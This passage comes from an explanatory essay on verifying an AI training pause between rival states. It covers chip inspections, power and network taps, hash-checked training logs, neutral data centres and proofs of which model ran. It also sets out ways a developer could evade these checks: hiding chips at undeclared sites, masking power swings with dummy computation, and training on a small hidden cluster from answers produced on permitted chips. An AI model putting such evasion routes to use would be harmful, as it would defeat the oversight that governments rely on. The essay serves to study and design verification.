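| Inspectors recognise forbidden work only half the time | 78% |
| Better algorithms reduce the chips needed to about 1,100 | 28% |
| The developer moves 9,000 of the 10,000 chips to an undeclared site | 26% |
| The run fills one of 100 equal data centres, and inspectors check 100 chips at each of three | 3% |
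| All 10,000 chips are undeclared | 0% |

The 3% figure matters because it reflects how people would naturally organise inspections. A truly random sample of 300 chips would take inspectors to about 95 of the 100 sites, which is expensive. An operator can also stop a job within seconds of inspectors arriving. Inspectors therefore need a record of what each chip has been doing and a way to sample that record without a visit.

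### Measuring power and network traffic

Electricity use is the simplest continuous record of a data centre's activity. Ten thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw very roughly 14 megawatts. With existing equipment, a meter that the operator can't tamper with could confirm that a data centre was shut or running at a tenth of its capacity. But chips can draw similar amounts of power whether they are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Large training runs often produce distinctive swings in power use, as thousands of chips compute and idle in unison, but an operator could smooth these out by running meaningless calculations.

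Network traffic contains much more information, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, while chips that serve customers mostly handle separate requests. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival states could use this traffic without revealing their secrets.

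Simple devices called taps would copy the traffic on the cables. The verifier would receive only signed hashes of the data, and the operator would keep the data itself. Later, the verifier would pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to put the matching data into a sealed computing environment. That environment would check the data against the hashes, re-run the work, and release only an agreed result, such as "this job used a permitted model".

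The taps must cover every cable, so guards and sensors would have to watch the building for hidden connections. Cankaya's targets for the system, which still exists mainly on paper, are a total cost below 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally below 1%, and an installation time of weeks or months. Harack and colleagues think engineers could build verification hardware outside the AI chips within several months of focused work, but see many unanswered questions about cost and difficulty at scale.

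The system doesn't have to be perfect, because a country that wants to stay in a treaty has to hide every violation. It has reason not to cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by what it would lose if caught, exceeds what it expects to gain. False alarms are harder to handle. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms. Treating each as cheating would wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheat pass off real violations as errors. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm and decide whether error or malice caused it.

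### Checking logs and weights against a declared run

Pacing would let some training continue, so verifiers would have to check that the permitted runs were as the developer described them. In a scheme the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally record a hash of the model weights they were holding. The developer would declare the run's code, data and starting point, and save copies of the weights along the way. A verifier could repeat the training between two successive copies to check that the first led to the second. The hashes from the chips should also match weights from a declared run. Small rounding differences between chips make an exact match difficult, so the two sides would have to agree on a tolerance.

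Suppose a developer saves a copy of the model every hour during a 90-day run, dividing the run into 2,160 segments. Repeating 22 of them takes about 1% of the original computing power. If the developer had misdescribed 10% of the segments, the verifier would have a 90% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^22). This check would show that the declared run was genuine, but it would not rule out other runs.

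Companies within one country could start with ordinary logs and an auditor. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job's user, chips, model and data, then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, and an auditor would verify the totals. In a blog version of the paper, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

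Even Amodei's waiting period would need this kind of accounting. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get round almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers.

Dean and Larsen admit their basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, it would be 60,000 chips in a fleet of a million, six times as many as the secret run needs. Such an audit could therefore show that a company had moved most of its chips from research to serving customers, which would be valuable for pacing, but not that the company had stopped training.

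### A data centre that neither side controls

Re-running a rival's work from its records requires a computer that both sides trust. The rival won't send its secrets to the verifier's machines, and the verifier won't trust results from the rival's machines. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard. The rival would load its code, data and weights there, the machines would confirm that these matched the earlier hashes, and the verifier's tests would run on them. Both sides would see the result without seeing each other's secrets.

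The hashes could come from network hardware or from "confidential computing", a feature of some existing chips that keeps data hidden during a calculation and certifies which program ran. Relying on a chip means trusting its manufacturer, which is difficult if one side's companies design it. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Cankaya tries to avoid the problem by repeating the same calculation on several different machines, including ones each side made itself, and comparing the answers.

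Such a data centre would be the strongest of these tools, because it could check the evidence against almost any rule. It is also among the least ready, and no rival powers appear to have built one. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries couldn't yet verify rules about the calculations inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

### Proving which model ran

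Cryptography might eventually replace some of this shared hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the secrets behind it. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, similar to a hash, and can then attach a proof to any reply. A false proof should fail the check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules.

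The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Producing proofs takes much more computing power, about 72 times as much as running the model alone, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

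That rules out proving every reply, but sampling would help here too. With 1% extra computing power, a provider could prove about one reply in 7,200, or nearly 1,400 a day for a service that handles ten million daily requests. If the provider had secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, 300 random proofs would expose this with 95% probability. The provider would have to commit to all its replies before learning which ones the checker wanted proved.

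FlashProve isn't ready to support a treaty. Pogorelec reports that the written design, the version with computer-checked proofs and the code that runs may not match exactly, and that the program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. FlashProve also covers only replies for which someone requests a proof, so a provider could prove every one of them while training a new model on other chips.

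Such proofs could still support a complete halt to training if combined with a full account of the chips. If they show that every declared chip spends its time running permitted models, then no declared chip is training a new one. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against relying too heavily on this approach. Checking the training itself is harder, but it would allow some training within limits. Amodei opposes a complete halt and wants a speed limit instead, so his proposal would need the harder method.

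### What could still escape

Methods that sample from a list of declared chips can't detect undeclared ones. A government might hide chips in a military base, buy them through front companies or leave some off the register when it begins. It might also spread a training run over many small sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that this will become possible with little loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, a verifier couldn't ignore small data centres. Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained power use and chip purchases, but 14 megawatts of power use is easy to hide inside a large factory.

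Training can also look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks using the same kind of computation it uses to serve customers, and its weights are updated only later. A developer could run the attempts openly on permitted chips, save the successful answers and use them to update the weights on a small hidden cluster. To catch this, verifiers would have to check which model ran, where the requests came from and what happened to the answers.

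Progress in algorithms is the hardest of these problems, because researchers can do much of the work with few chips. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 1,100 in two years. The same 300 inspections would find the training run only 28% of the time, and inspectors would need about 2,700 inspections to get back to 95%.

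A pause might slow this progress by preventing large experiments, but nobody can check what researchers are thinking. Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to stop publishing related research, but were less sure about asking them to stop the research itself. Even if every company complied with a long pause, they could come out of it with much better methods, and capabilities could jump when training resumed.

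### Missiles, uranium and chips

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, suggests that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles and bases, inspected each other's sites and stationed inspectors outside missile factories. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Harack and colleagues point out that new verification methods had made such a deal politically possible. AI chips share some of the features that helped, since they are physical, hard to make and produced in few factories.

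But the treaty banned a whole class of missile, so an inspector who found one had found a violation. Chips have many permitted uses, and a forbidden calculation leaves almost no physical trace once it is finished. Inspectors would also have to deal with millions of chips, mostly held by private companies with commercial secrets to protect. Unlike a missile, a trained model fits on a hard drive, so if a country trained one in secret, closing the data centre afterwards wouldn't undo the breach.

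Civilian nuclear power is a closer match, since the same equipment can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. International inspectors measure the material at declared plants and look for anything missing, but this reveals little about undeclared plants. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, some of it in nearby buildings they didn't inspect. Governments responded by giving inspectors wider rights to information and access. Because cheating might take only 90 days, an AI agreement would need similar rights from the start.

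Arms control also shows that detecting a violation doesn't end it. The United States spent years accusing Russia of breaking the missile treaty before withdrawing in 2019. Countries that agreed to an AI pause would need to decide beforehand how to respond to a violation, since the most obvious response, resuming their own training, would end the pause for everyone.
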